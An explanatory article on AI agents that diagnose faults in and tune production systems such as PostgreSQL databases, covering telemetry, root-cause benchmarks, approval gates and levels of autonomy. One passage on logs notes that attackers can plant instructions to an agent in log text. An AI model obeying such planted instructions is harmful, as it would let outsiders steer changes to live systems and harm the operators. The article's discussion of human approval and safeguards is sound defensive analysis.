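# AI agents that tune production systems, and when a human should approve their changes

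## What do these agents do, and how much may they do alone?

A tuning agent is a program that observes a running computer system, works out why it is slow or wasteful, and recommends or applies new settings. A setting, often called a "knob" in research papers, is a configurable value such as a memory limit or a cache size. Large systems have more settings than any one engineer knows well. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, has over 300. Engineers adjusted these values by hand for decades, and since the early 2000s they have been trying to automate the work. The newest agents use a large language model to decide what to examine next, and some have enough access to change a live system without human approval.

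### A slow database

A hypothetical web shop has order pages that depend on a PostgreSQL database. The shop has a fault that Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) produced on test machines and described in *A Case for Agentic Tuning*.

The database is part of the shop's production system, the live system that serves customers. The shop's service-level objective, or stated target, is to answer 99% of requests within 200 milliseconds. Engineers usually state latency, the time a request takes, as a percentile like this one because an average hides the slow requests. One Monday the 99th percentile rises from 180 to 225 milliseconds, so more than 1% of requests now take longer than 200 milliseconds. Throughput, the number of requests the system completes each second, has not changed.

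The agent starts with telemetry, the data a running system emits about itself. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), who surveyed research on language models in IT operations, sort this data into metrics, logs and traces. Metrics are measurements over time, such as CPU use, memory use and disk activity. In the shop, CPU use looks normal while disk writes have doubled. Logs are records of events, and the database's log has new entries about large temporary files. A trace follows one request through every service it touches. Here the traces show that the delay comes from a single query that sorts a customer's past orders, which rules out the web server and the payment service.

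The cause is a combination of two settings. `work_mem` limits the memory that one sort may use, by default to 4 megabytes, and PostgreSQL writes anything beyond that to temporary files. Over the weekend, an engineer had followed the standard advice and raised `shared_buffers` to a quarter of the machine's 8 gigabytes of memory. That left the operating system less spare memory for temporary files, so the overflow from large sorts now goes to disk. When Lin and colleagues tested the same two values, latency rose by 12–27% on seven of the 22 queries in a standard benchmark, the ones that sort or aggregate heavily.

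The agent proposes raising `work_mem` to 64 megabytes, which would fix the slow query but could exhaust the machine's memory. The limit applies to each sort separately, so 200 customers whose pages each trigger one large sort could together use 12.8 gigabytes on a machine that has 8. If that happened on a busy Friday, the database would run out of memory and the shop would go down, even if the change had worked on a quiet Monday. Lin and colleagues list the dependency between `work_mem` and the number of connections as one that PostgreSQL's documentation does not spell out.

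Engineers therefore seldom apply such a change everywhere at once. They start with a canary, a trial on a small part of the system, such as one copy of the database that answers a twentieth of the queries. If the trial shows a regression, meaning worse performance or reliability than before, they roll the setting back to its previous value. The canary keeps the blast radius small, because a bad setting affects only a few users before a person or program reverts it.

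### The control loop

The order of work in the shop (look, diagnose, decide, change, look again) is older than language models. In October 2001 IBM published a manifesto that described the growing complexity of software as the main obstacle to progress in the industry. IBM proposed autonomic computing, in which systems manage themselves according to goals that administrators set, much as the autonomic nervous system regulates the heartbeat without conscious effort. Two IBM researchers, Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess, described the design in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003). A program called the autonomic manager is paired with the resource it manages and repeats four steps, all using a shared store of knowledge: monitor, analyse, plan and execute.

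*A survey of Autonomic Computing* (Huebscher and McCann, 2008) describes the sensors and effectors that connect the manager to the resource. Sensors collect figures such as response time, disk use and memory use. Effectors carry out changes, which can be coarse, like adding a server to a group, or fine, like altering one configuration value. IBM's training slides (2004) describe monitoring as collecting details and organising them into situations that need analysis, and analysis as determining whether a change is necessary. That check matters because a manager that always finds something to change will eventually damage a system that was working well.

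In the shop, monitoring produces the disk and latency figures, and analysis produces the diagnosis. Planning sets the new value and the canary, and execution runs the command that writes the value. The knowledge store would hold last weekend's change and the outcomes of earlier ones. A person can step in anywhere in this loop, but usually does so between planning and execution, when there is a specific proposal to judge and nothing has been changed yet.

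### From fixed rules to agents that choose their next check

The simplest way to fill the loop is with rules that an engineer writes in advance. Huebscher and McCann give the example of a rule that increases the number of active web servers when 95% of their response times exceed two seconds and spare resources exist. Such a rule is easy to run and predictable, but it cannot detect when it does not fit the case. In the shop, where the trouble is a sort in the database, it would add web servers and leave the query as slow as before. Rules can also conflict, as when the web servers and the application servers behind them both need more machines than there are, and this may become apparent only while the system is running. *From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, 2026), an account of network operations at Microsoft Azure, describes such rules as brittle because they fail silently on kinds of failure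 that nobody foresaw.

Early commercial products went a little further than bare rules. A 2004 IBM tutorial on the DB2 database describes a "Health Center" that monitored the database, notified the administrator when a metric crossed a threshold, suggested a remedy, and could start corrective action on request.

Statistical methods came next. The analyst firm Gartner introduced the term AIOps, for artificial intelligence in IT operations, in 2016, and it came to cover programs that learn what normal telemetry looks like and flag departures from it. These detectors scan large volumes of data efficiently, but they usually return only a score or a label, so an operator still has to connect the symptoms and choose a response. Later versions added a map of the dependencies between services, which helped them trace a fault back towards its origin. Zhang and colleagues describe limits shared by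 all these methods. Engineers had to train each model for one particular system, and its accuracy could drop markedly after even minor changes to that system. Each model also did only one task, so a full diagnosis needed several at once.

Language models changed how an investigation proceeds. A detector puts every incident through the same steps in the same order, whereas an agent chooses each step based on what it has found so far. It may query traces after seeing high latency, turn to recent software releases when several services could still be the cause, or stop and call a person when the evidence runs out. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) treats this choice of the next observation or action as the defining property of an agent, ahead of fluent writing. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues,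 2026) similarly defines an agentic system as one that keeps track of its state across steps, selects tools or actions, and carries out multi-step plans, possibly with human approval at some steps.

Letting an agent choose its next check does not guarantee a good result. In a case study from *DiagDBench* (2026), a test of database diagnosis, the researchers deliberately slowed a PostgreSQL database. They left a transaction open, which blocked a change to the database's structure and made later readers queue behind that change. They also added a dozen background clients working under restrictive settings. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had ten rounds to investigate. Much as a human administrator would, it inspected locks, cleared out queries and sessions, and refreshed the statistics that the database uses to plan its work, but the gains were modest. Zhao and colleagues still prefer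 older, specialised detectors for scoring telemetry at high frequency, and see language models as useful for interpreting alerts and deciding what to analyse next.

### Tuning and mitigation

Agents in this loop do two kinds of work, tuning and mitigation. Tuning makes a working system faster or cheaper. For databases, *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) defines it as selecting and adjusting settings and indexes to improve performance and efficiency. Mitigation restores a failing service, whether or not it removes the cause. Kephart and Chess made the same distinction in 2003, calling the two self-optimisation and self-healing.

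Mitigating a problem does not always remove its cause, as an example from Zhao and colleagues shows. A new release of a payment service keeps objects in a cache with no size limit. Memory fills, the program pauses more and more often to reclaim it, and payment calls slow down. The checkout page then retries those calls, which adds traffic and slows everything further, until the service misses its objective. Restarting the service empties the memory and lowers latency for a while, whereas rolling back the release removes the cause. Both are mitigations, and an operator working in the middle of the night may reasonably choose the restart.

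Agents use largely the same tools to optimize systems as to repair them. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent is named for site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large services running. Its documentation lists "proactive optimization", such as resizing machines to suit their usage, next to on-call repairs. The agent does both through one command-line interface with one set of permissions, so if it can enlarge a machine to end an outage, it can also shrink it to save money.

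Much of the risk carries over along with the tools. In either case, a wrong diagnosis leads to a wrong change, and a change can harm parts of the system other than the one the agent changed. Kephart and Chess warned that tuning one large subsystem can have unanticipated effects on the entire system, and the shop's memory limit is a small example.

During an outage, every minute without action does harm, which is an argument for letting software act at once. A tuning change can nearly always wait until morning, because the system already works and the worst result of doing nothing is that it stays as slow as it was. The case for skipping human review is therefore weaker for tuning than for repair. Yet most of the research on agents that can change live systems concerns repair, so its results apply only partly to tuning. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models and found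 that tests of agents with write access were concentrated in mitigation.

### Three modes of authority

An agent's authority is what it may do without a new human decision (the phrase is from Zhao and colleagues). The word "new" matters because a person has always decided something beforehand, if only to switch the agent on. Authority comes in three modes: recommend only, act on approval, and act within limits.

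An agent that may only recommend changes reads telemetry and reports what it finds, and people decide on any changes and make them. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes one such agent, Google's AI Alert, which has read-only access. It intercepts an alert before the on-call engineer sees it and spends about two minutes querying monitoring data, logs and recent changes. It then attaches its findings to the alert, including possible causes, with links to the source data.

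An agent that acts on approval prepares a change, then stops at an approval gate, where it must wait for a human decision. Azure SRE Agent's Review mode works this way, and Microsoft illustrates it with an invented incident. At 3:47 a.m., an alert reports high memory use on a service. The agent finds memory at 94% after a two-hour climb, no recent release, and a similar past incident that a restart resolved. It posts this evidence and proposes restarting the service, with buttons to Approve or Deny. Once someone approves, the agent restarts the service and checks that memory has come down. The cause of the climb is still unknown, as is typical of mitigation.

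An agent that acts within limits makes the change itself, within bounds that people set beforehand. In the same product's Autonomous mode, the agent restarts a slow service and reports afterwards. Even in this mode, it never runs delete commands and cannot modify a resource that an administrator has locked as read-only. The web shop's owners might let the agent raise `work_mem` to as much as 16 megabytes on its own and require approval for anything higher. At 16 megabytes, 200 simultaneous sorts would take 3.2 gigabytes, which still fits in memory. One agent can also work in different modes for different jobs. Microsoft lets customers choose the mode for each incident response plan and each scheduled task.

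None of this measures how capable the agent is. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision: developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one handle a simple, well-defined task alone. Malik's account of five generations of network operations supports this. Third-generation systems apply fixed rules by themselves within bounds, while the AI systems of the fourth generation can analyse far more but must wait for human approval. Capability is still relevant, and *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) takes the reasonable position that an assessment of what an agent can do informs the level of autonomy it receives but does not determine it.

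Microsoft separates an agent's run mode, which determines whether it must ask for approval, from its permissions, which determine what resources it can reach. An agent that needs no approval can do little harm if it can reach only one test server, but if an agent can reach everything and must ask before each change, approval is the only safeguard.

Published scales tend to combine these things into a single number, but the same number means different things on different scales. A reader cannot tell from "Level 3" alone whether an agent can change the system at all. At Level 3 of IBM's early road map, as Nextgov's *IBM's autonomic goals* (2004) reported it, a system analyses problems and suggests changes. At Level 3 of Zhao and colleagues' scale, it may carry out a change that a person has approved. At Google's Level 3, it acts without approval in well-defined cases.

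An action is the same whether an agent takes it alone or a human approves it first. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether a change can be undone depends on the change and on how hard it is to reverse in practice. Approving a deletion does not make it reversible. Risk also depends on the circumstances. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the example of draining a cell, which means taking one group of servers out of the pool that receives traffic. This may be low-risk on an ordinary day, but it is high-risk during a regional peak, when the remaining servers have little spare capacity.

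## How does an agent get from logs, CPU and memory readings to a cause?

When a service fails, dozens of readings can look abnormal at once, and an agent has to work out which ones lead to something worth fixing. Zhao and colleagues define a root cause as the earliest condition in the chain of events that an operator could have acted on. So the root cause is not always the first or largest abnormal reading, and an incident can have several root causes. In the earlier payment service example, the cause is the release with the unlimited cache, but an agent first sees high CPU use, slow checkouts and abandoned orders.

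### What each kind of telemetry shows

Metrics show when a resource came under strain and on which machine, but not which requests used it, and an average over a minute can hide a two-second pause. *EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which ordinary code picks out abnormal readings and a language model then interprets them. The system treats metrics that are always near their maximum as a special case, because no upper threshold can catch a fault there. Memory use is often one of these metrics, since many programs keep the memory they have reserved, and it may be at 90% whether or not the program is in trouble.

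Logs can reveal problems that metrics miss. For example, a burst of messages about garbage collection, the process by which a program finds and frees memory it no longer needs, can reveal a memory shortage. But a log contains only the events that developers chose to record. Its format may also change with a new release, and an agent can mistake the new wording for new behaviour. An attacker may also plant instructions to the agent in the log text, so telemetry is untrusted input.

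Traces show where a request spent its time, so an agent can use them to follow a delay from the checkout page to the payment service, but they do not explain why the payment service was slow. Their value varies widely between systems. Without traces, Wang and colleagues' system solved 45.1 percentage points fewer cases on records from a telecom system, but only 3.7 points fewer on a bank's records. In the telecom system, faults in a whole machine barely showed in that machine's own metrics and appeared mainly as slow requests to the programs it hosted.

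Agents also read records of releases and configuration edits. These records show what changed and when, but they cannot show whether a change contributed to the failure.

### Tracing the payment failure to a release

The times and figures in this version of the payment example are invented. At 13:00 the payment team releases version 4.2 to 10 of the service's 20 copies and leaves the other 10 on version 4.1 overnight. The checkout page waits 500 milliseconds for a payment call and retries up to twice. By 14:12 the version 4.2 copies are stalling, and at 14:20 checkout misses its latency objective.

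The agent first compares current readings with normal ones. CPU use on the payment machines is 95%, up from the usual 50%. A single high reading is weak evidence of a problem, so Wang and colleagues count a metric as abnormal only if it stays outside its usual range for several samples in a row. Even a lasting anomaly may be harmless. Papapanagiotou and colleagues note that a feature launch or an ordinary shift in traffic can look like a failure. The agent therefore checks the CPU reading against something users notice, such as checkout latency, which shows when the problem began but not where it is.

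By now checkout, payment and the order queue have all raised alerts. One fault often sets off alerts in every service that depends on the faulty one, so the agent uses a dependency map to group them into a single incident. If the payment service's memory warning were mistakenly sent to another team as a separate incident, whoever was investigating checkout might never see that evidence.

Next the agent compares the incident's timeline with recent changes and finds two. The payment release went out at 13:00, and the checkout team released a new page layout at 14:15, five minutes before the alert. The layout release was closer to the alert, but that alone doesn't show that it caused the incident.

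There are now four plausible explanations: a surge in customers, a slow database behind the payment service, the new checkout layout, and the payment release. Zhao and colleagues recommend that, for each hypothesis, the agent record the evidence for and against it and the symptoms it doesn't explain, so that the agent does not base every later query on an early guess. They also recommend looking for the observation that would best distinguish the hypotheses. More CPU data would not help, because any of the four could raise the load on the payment service. A slow database would do so by causing retries.

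Counting orders is more useful because it distinguishes retries from a surge in customers. Customers are placing as many orders as usual, but calls to the payment service have risen by 75%. Retries account for the increase, since half of all calls are timing out and each order allows up to two retries, for an average of 1.75 calls per order (1 + 0.5 + 0.25). Traces then show that the database is responding as fast as usual and that the delay is inside the payment service.

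That leaves the two releases, and the most informative query compares payment copies by version. All 20 copies receive the same mix of calls from the same checkout page, so a fault in the page layout would affect both versions alike. But memory on the version 4.2 copies has been climbing since 13:00, more than an hour before the new layout existed, while memory on the version 4.1 copies is flat, so the payment release is the cause. A memory snapshot from a version 4.2 copy would show the cache filling the memory, and the code would show that the cache has no limit.

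This also explains the CPU reading. The garbage collector looks for objects that nothing in the program refers to any more, but the cache still refers to everything it holds, so each pass frees very little and the next one starts sooner. These passes and the retried calls keep the processors busy. Adding processors would make the passes faster but wouldn't free the memory.

A restart would help only until the cache filled again, a little over an hour later, and it would destroy the memory contents that could have identified the cache. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces this danger by separating diagnosis from repair. One component can run only read-only commands, and another makes changes from an approved list. If the incident record lists the restart as the fix, it can also mislead an agent that retrieves it later into restarting again.

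Rolling back to version 4.1 also restarts the copies, so an immediate drop in latency would not confirm the diagnosis. Checking whether memory stays flat for the next two hours is a better test.

An agent should stop investigating when the evidence distinguishes between the remaining hypotheses, as it does here. If the team had replaced all 20 copies at once, there would be no old version to compare with the new one, and the agent would have only the timing of the memory climb. It could then ask for a memory snapshot, or list the open hypotheses and pass the case to a person. Google's AI Operator, an agent that responds to production alerts, escalates to an engineer when it cannot find a cause or when the case is outside its safe limits. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, it also posts its whole investigation so that the engineer does not have to start over.

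### How often do agents find the cause?

Nearly all the measurements concern failures rather than tuning, and most use faults that researchers introduced deliberately. The best-known test, Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025), contains 335 failures from three enterprise systems and more than 68 gigabytes of telemetry. For each question, the agent must identify some combination of the faulty component, the reason and the time. An answer counts as correct only if every requested item is right, and the time must be within 60 seconds of the true one. The best result at publication was 11.34%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet using RCA-Agent, a program that let the model write and run its own analysis code.

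Scores have since risen to about four times that level.

| Method | Model | Cases solved | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCA-Agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.3% | Microsoft |
| RCA-Agent | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13.1% | Wang and colleagues |
| RCA-Agent | GPT-5.2 | 22.1% | Gopal and Krishnan |
| RCAFlow | DeepSeek-V3 | 38.8% | Gopal and Krishnan |
| EviRCA | Qwen3.7-Plus | 40.6% | Wang and colleagues |
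| EviRCA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.9% | Wang and colleagues |

The GPT-5.2 and RCAFlow rows are averages across the three systems, weighted by number of cases. The results for each system come from *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026). Gopal and Krishnan ran RCA-Agent themselves and took the RCAFlow scores from its developers. The *OpenRCA* page on LLM Stats, an aggregator, gives a second-hand score of 34.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and lists no other models.

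Newer models account for part of the rise, but the design around the model seems to matter more. When both methods used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, RCA-Agent solved 13.1% of cases and EviRCA solved 43.9%. EviRCA also used 15 to 26 times fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes, because the model never read the raw telemetry. These results somewhat overstate EviRCA's advantage over earlier methods, because Wang and colleagues compared it with the two methods from the original benchmark, and RCAFlow had already solved nearly 39% with an older model.

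OpenRCA is in some ways easier than real operations, because the agent receives the right half-hour of telemetry and a list of possible components and reasons. EviRCA also relies on being given the number of faults. But the scoring is strict. An agent that names the right component and reason but misses the time by two minutes scores zero, even though an engineer would find the answer useful. EviRCA got 54–56% of the individual items right.

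A correct answer can also rest on bad reasoning. OpenRCA 2.0 adds labels for each step between cause and symptom, and *DataTrace* (2026), which describes a related test for data systems, reports its finding that a large share of correct answers lacked support in the evidence. Tests that compare the wording of a diagnosis with a reference text have a similar weakness, because similar wording can mask a partly wrong diagnosis (*Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, 2026). Such errors matter when an agent goes on to make a change, because a lucky guess about one failure doesn't show that the agent will diagnose the next one correctly.

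Other recent tests are designed to resemble on-call work more closely. In *ORCA-Bench*, a project of the company Traversal with Columbia University and Cornell Tech, Gong, Choi and colleagues place agents in simulated on-call environments modelled on production. Zhao and colleagues report that access to source code changed every measure in ORCA-Bench, so a score means little unless the reader knows what the agent could read. In the ITBench-AA results that Hugging Face published in 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 47%. ITBench-AA penalises an agent for listing symptoms alongside the true cause. Longer investigations did not necessarily score higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%, while the much cheaper Gemma 4 31B averaged 58 turns and scored 37%.

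### Why diagnoses go wrong

The most common error is to blame a component affected by the fault instead of the one that caused it. Wang and colleagues examined the single-fault cases that EviRCA failed, and in 35% of them the model had chosen an affected component whose readings looked worse than those of the faulty one. In the payment example, the model would likely blame checkout, since every delayed payment shows up there as a failed or repeated request. The faulty component was missing from the extracted evidence in only 22.5% of the failures, so the model usually had the relevant evidence and misjudged it. Two models from different developers also failed largely the same cases, which suggests that switching to another model of similar strength would not help much.

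One case from the telecom system shows how an agent can avoid this error. Six components looked abnormal between 04:00 and 04:30. Service to users began to get worse at 04:19, so the agent ruled out two databases whose connections had spiked around 04:01 to 04:03. One container, an isolated copy of a program, had slowed by a factor of 3.9. The machine hosting it also showed high CPU use, but another container on that machine was healthy, so the machine was not at fault. The agent correctly reported a CPU fault in the slow container.

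Choosing the earliest anomaly instead of the largest is not reliable either. Gopal and Krishnan gave an agent a five-step procedure that included a preference for the earliest candidate. When they removed that preference, the number of solved cases rose from 11 to 19 out of 78, and the median error in the reported time fell from 700 seconds to 34. They attribute the difference to traces of the previous fault, which often remained at the start of the half-hour window. The result comes from one run on one deployment, and closely spaced test faults may exaggerate the problem. Still, an agent in a busy production system can make the same mistake when one incident closely follows another.

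Clock errors can make an effect appear to come before its cause. In the payment example, garbage-collection stalls begin at 14:12 and retries at 14:13. If the payment machine's clock runs three minutes fast, its log shows the stalls beginning at 14:15, so the retries appear to have caused them. Even with accurate clocks, an agent has to convert OpenRCA timestamps to the same unit before comparing them, since some files record time in seconds and others in milliseconds.

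Missing data can lead an agent to blame a healthy component or overlook a faulty one. Zhang and colleagues note that metrics often go missing in transmission or storage, so a gap does not necessarily mean that a component has failed. Many systems keep traces for only a sample of requests, so a rare slow path may not appear in them. A closely monitored component also produces more evidence and can look more suspicious than one that nobody measures. On the third OpenRCA system, an online marketplace, EviRCA's extraction step missed the true component in 89.6% of the network faults it failed to diagnose, so the model could not have identified that component however well it reasoned.

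A change can also coincide with a failure without causing it, as the new checkout layout did. Google's investigation dashboards first match changes to the alert, and a later stage of analysis examines whether a likely candidate, such as a recent release, caused the failure.

### Written procedures

Engineers can give an agent some of the judgement it lacks by writing diagnostic procedures for it to follow. Pei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flow-of-Action* by injecting 90 faults of nine kinds, such as CPU stress and lost network packets, into a demonstration online shop with more than ten services. Their agent, which followed written procedures, scored 64.01%. An agent that used the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, but alternated freely between reasoning and using tools scored 35.50%.

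Each of those two figures is the average of a score for locating the fault and a score for identifying its type, though they are sometimes quoted as accuracy in location alone. The better agent scored 70.89% on location and 57.12% on type, against 47.67% and 23.33% for the other. The scoring was lenient, since an agent could name up to three causes and lost only a tenth of a point for each wrong one. The better agent also had several helper agents, so procedures do not explain the whole gap. In a test that better isolates their effect, using the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, removing the procedures cut the average score from 54.06% to 15.39%.

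Written rules also help on OpenRCA, where RCAFlow solves about 12% of cases without them and nearly 39% with them. Gopal and Krishnan had a model derive rules from analyses of past failures on one deployment of the marketplace, with the correct answers supplied, then tested the rules on a second deployment. Solved cases there rose from 11 to 28 out of 78, and the gain remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But the two deployments shared the same design and kinds of fault, so the rules may not carry over to a different system. A rule that was correct last year can also become unsafe after a change in architecture. Zhao and colleagues advise storing each rule with the software versions it applies to and the date someone last checked it.

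### Do engineers restore service faster?

An incomplete diagnosis can still save time, because an engineer can check a good lead quickly and discard a bad one. Google's internal incident tools give the on-call engineer one likely cause and steps to verify it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that this cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10% in an A/B test, which compared incidents handled with and without this help. They do not give the number of incidents or a margin of error.

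They also credit the investigation dashboards with cutting time to mitigation by roughly 44%, but describe no control group. That figure covers only "supported incidents", and the dashboards depend on more than a hundred specialised checks that individual product teams wrote. Teams may well have written checks for the failures they understood best, which would have been quicker to resolve anyway. The 10% is therefore the better estimate of what AI assistance adds. Both figures measure time to mitigation, not how often the suggested cause was right.

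## How does an agent choose better settings?

A diagnosis identifies what is slowing a system down, but not which value would fix it. In the web shop, an agent that had correctly identified `work_mem` as the cause would still have to choose between 8, 16 and 64 megabytes. The best choice depends on the other settings, the machine and the number of customers. The evidence on this question concerns tuning rather than repair, but most of it comes from test machines under artificial load.

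### CPU and memory limits

The easiest settings to choose are the CPU and memory limits placed on each program by a cluster, a group of machines run as one. The cluster slows down a program that reaches its CPU limit and kills one that exceeds its memory limit. Engineers therefore tend to request much more than their programs need, and the surplus goes unused.

Google replaced much of this guesswork with a system that Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues described in *Autopilot* (2020). Autopilot records how much CPU and memory each program uses and gives recent readings more weight. A CPU reading loses half its weight every 12 hours, and a memory reading every 48. Autopilot then sets the program's limit 10–15% above a high point in that record, such as the peak for a program that must not run out of memory. A program whose memory use peaked at 3 gigabytes would get a limit of about 3.3 to 3.45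 gigabytes, even if its owner had asked for 6. A second version runs many such rules at once, with different weights and margins, and uses whichever would have worked best for that program in the past.

Programs under Autopilot left 23% of their limits unused, compared with 46% for programs whose owners set limits by hand. The number of programs severely affected by running out of memory also fell by a factor of 10. Many teams chose whether to use Autopilot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, waste and crashes both fell, even though tighter limits would normally cause more crashes. By 2020, programs under Autopilot accounted for more than 48% of the resources in use across Google's machines.

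This method is now available outside Google. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running programs on clusters, has an optional Vertical Pod Autoscaler that also bases sizes on past use, giving more weight to recent use, and adds a margin. Operators can let it apply new sizes or only recommend them. Applying a new size used to require restarting the program, but Kubernetes 1.35, released in December 2025, made resizing a running program a stable feature.

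This works because the agent can work out the right limit almost directly from past use. It works less well when future use differs from past use, as on the shop's first big sale day.

### Searching for good settings

Most database settings have no such record, because past telemetry does not show how the system would have run with a different value. An agent therefore has to try values, but it cannot test every combination. Four values for each of 15 settings make more than a billion combinations, which would take about 2,000 years to test at one minute each.

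The quickest alternative is to follow rules from the manual. PGTune, a free tool, turns PostgreSQL's documentation into formulas based on the machine's memory and processors, and needs no trials. But it can't detect when a rule doesn't fit, and its formulas include the 25% rule for `shared_buffers` that slowed the shop's sorts.

Bayesian optimisation learns from trials and tries to need few of them. It starts with a handful of measurements and fits a statistical model to them. For any untried combination of settings, the model gives a predicted performance and a measure of its own uncertainty. The optimiser then chooses the next trial by weighing the two, often with a formula called expected improvement:

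EI(x) = E[max(0, f(x) − best)]

Here f(x) is the throughput under settings x, "best" is the highest throughput measured so far, and E is the average over the values possible under the model. Suppose the best result so far is 1,000 requests per second. The model predicts 1,020 for combination A with certainty. For combination B, it assigns equal probability to 880 and 1,080. A's expected improvement is 20 and B's is 40 (half of 80), so the optimiser tries B, even though B's average of 980 is below the current best.

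The formula counts a bad result as zero, not as a loss. That is reasonable on a test machine, where a slow minute does almost no harm. On a live database, customers would have a 50% chance of getting slower service.

CDBTune (2019) uses reinforcement learning instead. It feeds a database's internal measurements into a neural network, which outputs new settings, and then trains the network with a reward based on the resulting performance. The network gradually learns which changes suit which conditions. In principle it can learn how settings depend on each other, but Lin and colleagues say the method needs thousands of trials.

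Language models can save trials because they already contain some information about what each setting does. GPTuner uses a language model to extract sensible ranges for 57 settings from manuals and community guides. A Bayesian optimiser then uses these ranges in 30 to 100 trials. E2ETune uses a smaller model, trained on past tuning results, to produce values for 44 settings in one step, with no search.

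A tuner that uses knowledge from manuals can still try unsafe settings. When Lin and colleagues ran GPTuner on small virtual machines, 19–32% of its trials crashed the database or severely degraded it.

### AgenticDB, step by step

Newer agents use the language model throughout the search to diagnose what is limiting the system and change the relevant settings. *AgenticDB* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2027) describes one such agent. Its closest predecessor, AgentTune, selects a few database settings and narrows their ranges before the search starts. AgenticDB keeps nearly all database settings available and can also change the operating system's settings.

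In one test, an agent tuned a PostgreSQL database under a read-only load, on a server with 12 virtual processors and 64 gigabytes of memory.

AgenticDB first builds a profile. It records the software versions, hardware and current settings, runs the workload once to measure a baseline, and collects PostgreSQL's statistics on caching, disk activity and locks. It also lists the settings it may change, leaving out any that are read-only, unsupported, deprecated or explicitly unsafe.

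A language model then diagnoses the bottleneck, considering candidates such as too little cache, slow log writes, overloaded processors, queries waiting for locks, and sorts that spill to disk. In this test the database was writing almost nothing, which ruled out slow log writes. It was reading many blocks from storage and repeatedly discarding cached ones, and the processors were busy, so the model attributed the bottleneck to the cache and the work of running queries.

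Next the model proposes changes and gives the expected effect, risks and evidence for each. Here it raised `effective_cache_size` to 48 gigabytes. Although that is most of the machine's 64 gigabytes, the setting reserves no memory, according to the *Query Planning* chapter of the PostgreSQL manual. The planner, the part of the database that decides how to run each query, only uses it as an estimate of how much data is cached.

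The model also forced PostgreSQL to reuse one general plan for each repeated query. This saves planning time and suits a benchmark whose queries are all alike. On a real system it could slow some queries down. According to the manual, a general plan may be inefficient when the best plan depends on the values in the query. In the shop, the best plan for fetching a new customer's three orders may be a poor one for fetching a wholesaler's 50,000.

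Ordinary code, not a language model, then validates the proposal. It checks that each setting exists, that its value has the right type and falls within the allowed range and the hardware's limits, and that the settings have no known conflicts with each other. It rejects settings on a list of dangerous ones. It also checks whether the model was right about which changes need a restart. If any check fails, the code sends the proposal back to the model for revision.

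If the proposal passes, AgenticDB applies it, restarting the database if necessary, and confirms that the new values have taken effect. It then reruns the workload and measures performance and the internal statistics. The statistics can show that a bottleneck has moved even when throughput has barely changed.

If the database fails to start or the workload crashes, a recovery component reads the error logs and tries to repair the faulty setting. If it can't, it restores the last configuration that worked. After each round, AgenticDB decides whether to continue in the same direction, look for another bottleneck, move on to the operating system or stop.

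Yang and colleagues illustrate the loop with an eight-round run. After three rounds of improvements, the agent tries a more aggressive setting for writing data to disk in round four, which makes performance worse. It restores the previous configuration, records the failure, and avoids repeating it in later rounds. In round seven, the agent gains a little more performance from changes to the operating system, and it stops when round eight brings no improvement. Failed rounds like the fourth are a normal part of the method, because the agent learns partly from changes that slow the database down.

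### AgenticDB's gains

Yang and colleagues compared AgenticDB with four other tuners on eight workloads. Each tuner had at most 100 minutes, and all those based on a large language model used GPT-5.5. AgenticDB found the best configuration of the five on every workload. Its gain over the next-best tuner averaged 118.1% but varied greatly between workloads.

| Workload | Strongest rival | AgenticDB's gain over it | Minutes to best result (AgenticDB / rival) |
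|---|---|---|---|
| MySQL, key-value lookups and updates | AgentTune | 51.6% | 27.3 / 45.0 |
| MySQL, reads | GPTuner | 8.5% | 9.5 / 37.8 |
| MySQL, writes | GPTuner | 337.7% | 30.3 / 22.4 |
| MySQL, reads and writes | AgentTune | 67.0% | 11.7 / 65.9 |
| MySQL, analytical queries | GPTuner | 5.7% | 46.8 / 20.4 |
| PostgreSQL, reads | DB-BERT | 124.3% | 12.4 / 35.6 |
| PostgreSQL, writes | AgentTune | 201.8% | 24.7 / 2.7 |
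| PostgreSQL, reads and writes | AgentTune | 148.3% | 17.0 / 2.5 |

DB-BERT combines hints from manuals with reinforcement learning. CDBTune came last on seven of the eight workloads, but the test was poorly suited to it because each run took about a minute and the 100-minute limit allowed at most 100 trials.

On every workload except the analytical one, the score is throughput divided by 95th percentile latency, so a gain of 118% does not mean that the database became more than twice as fast. For example, a configuration that raises throughput by 50% and cuts that latency by a third improves its score by 125%. On the analytical workload, the score is the total running time of the queries, which was 165.8 seconds with AgenticDB's configuration and 175.7 seconds with GPTuner's.

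The two largest gains are on write workloads, and they may come partly from weaker protection against data loss. When log writes are the bottleneck, AgenticDB may change MySQL's `innodb_flush_log_at_trx_commit` setting. By default, MySQL forces every completed transaction to disk before confirming it. Relaxing the setting makes writes much faster, but a crash can then lose about the last second of confirmed transactions. Yang and colleagues list the chosen database settings for only two workloads, neither of which involves writes, so readers cannot tell whether this change contributed to the gains. An engineer approving such a change needs to know whether it weakens crash protection, which throughput figures do not show.

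The operating-system settings helped on five of the eight workloads, by 1.1% to 24.0%. Of the language models tested, GPT-5.5 gave the best results overall, at an average cost of $3.97 per workload, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did somewhat worse at $0.26.

### Validation and recovery

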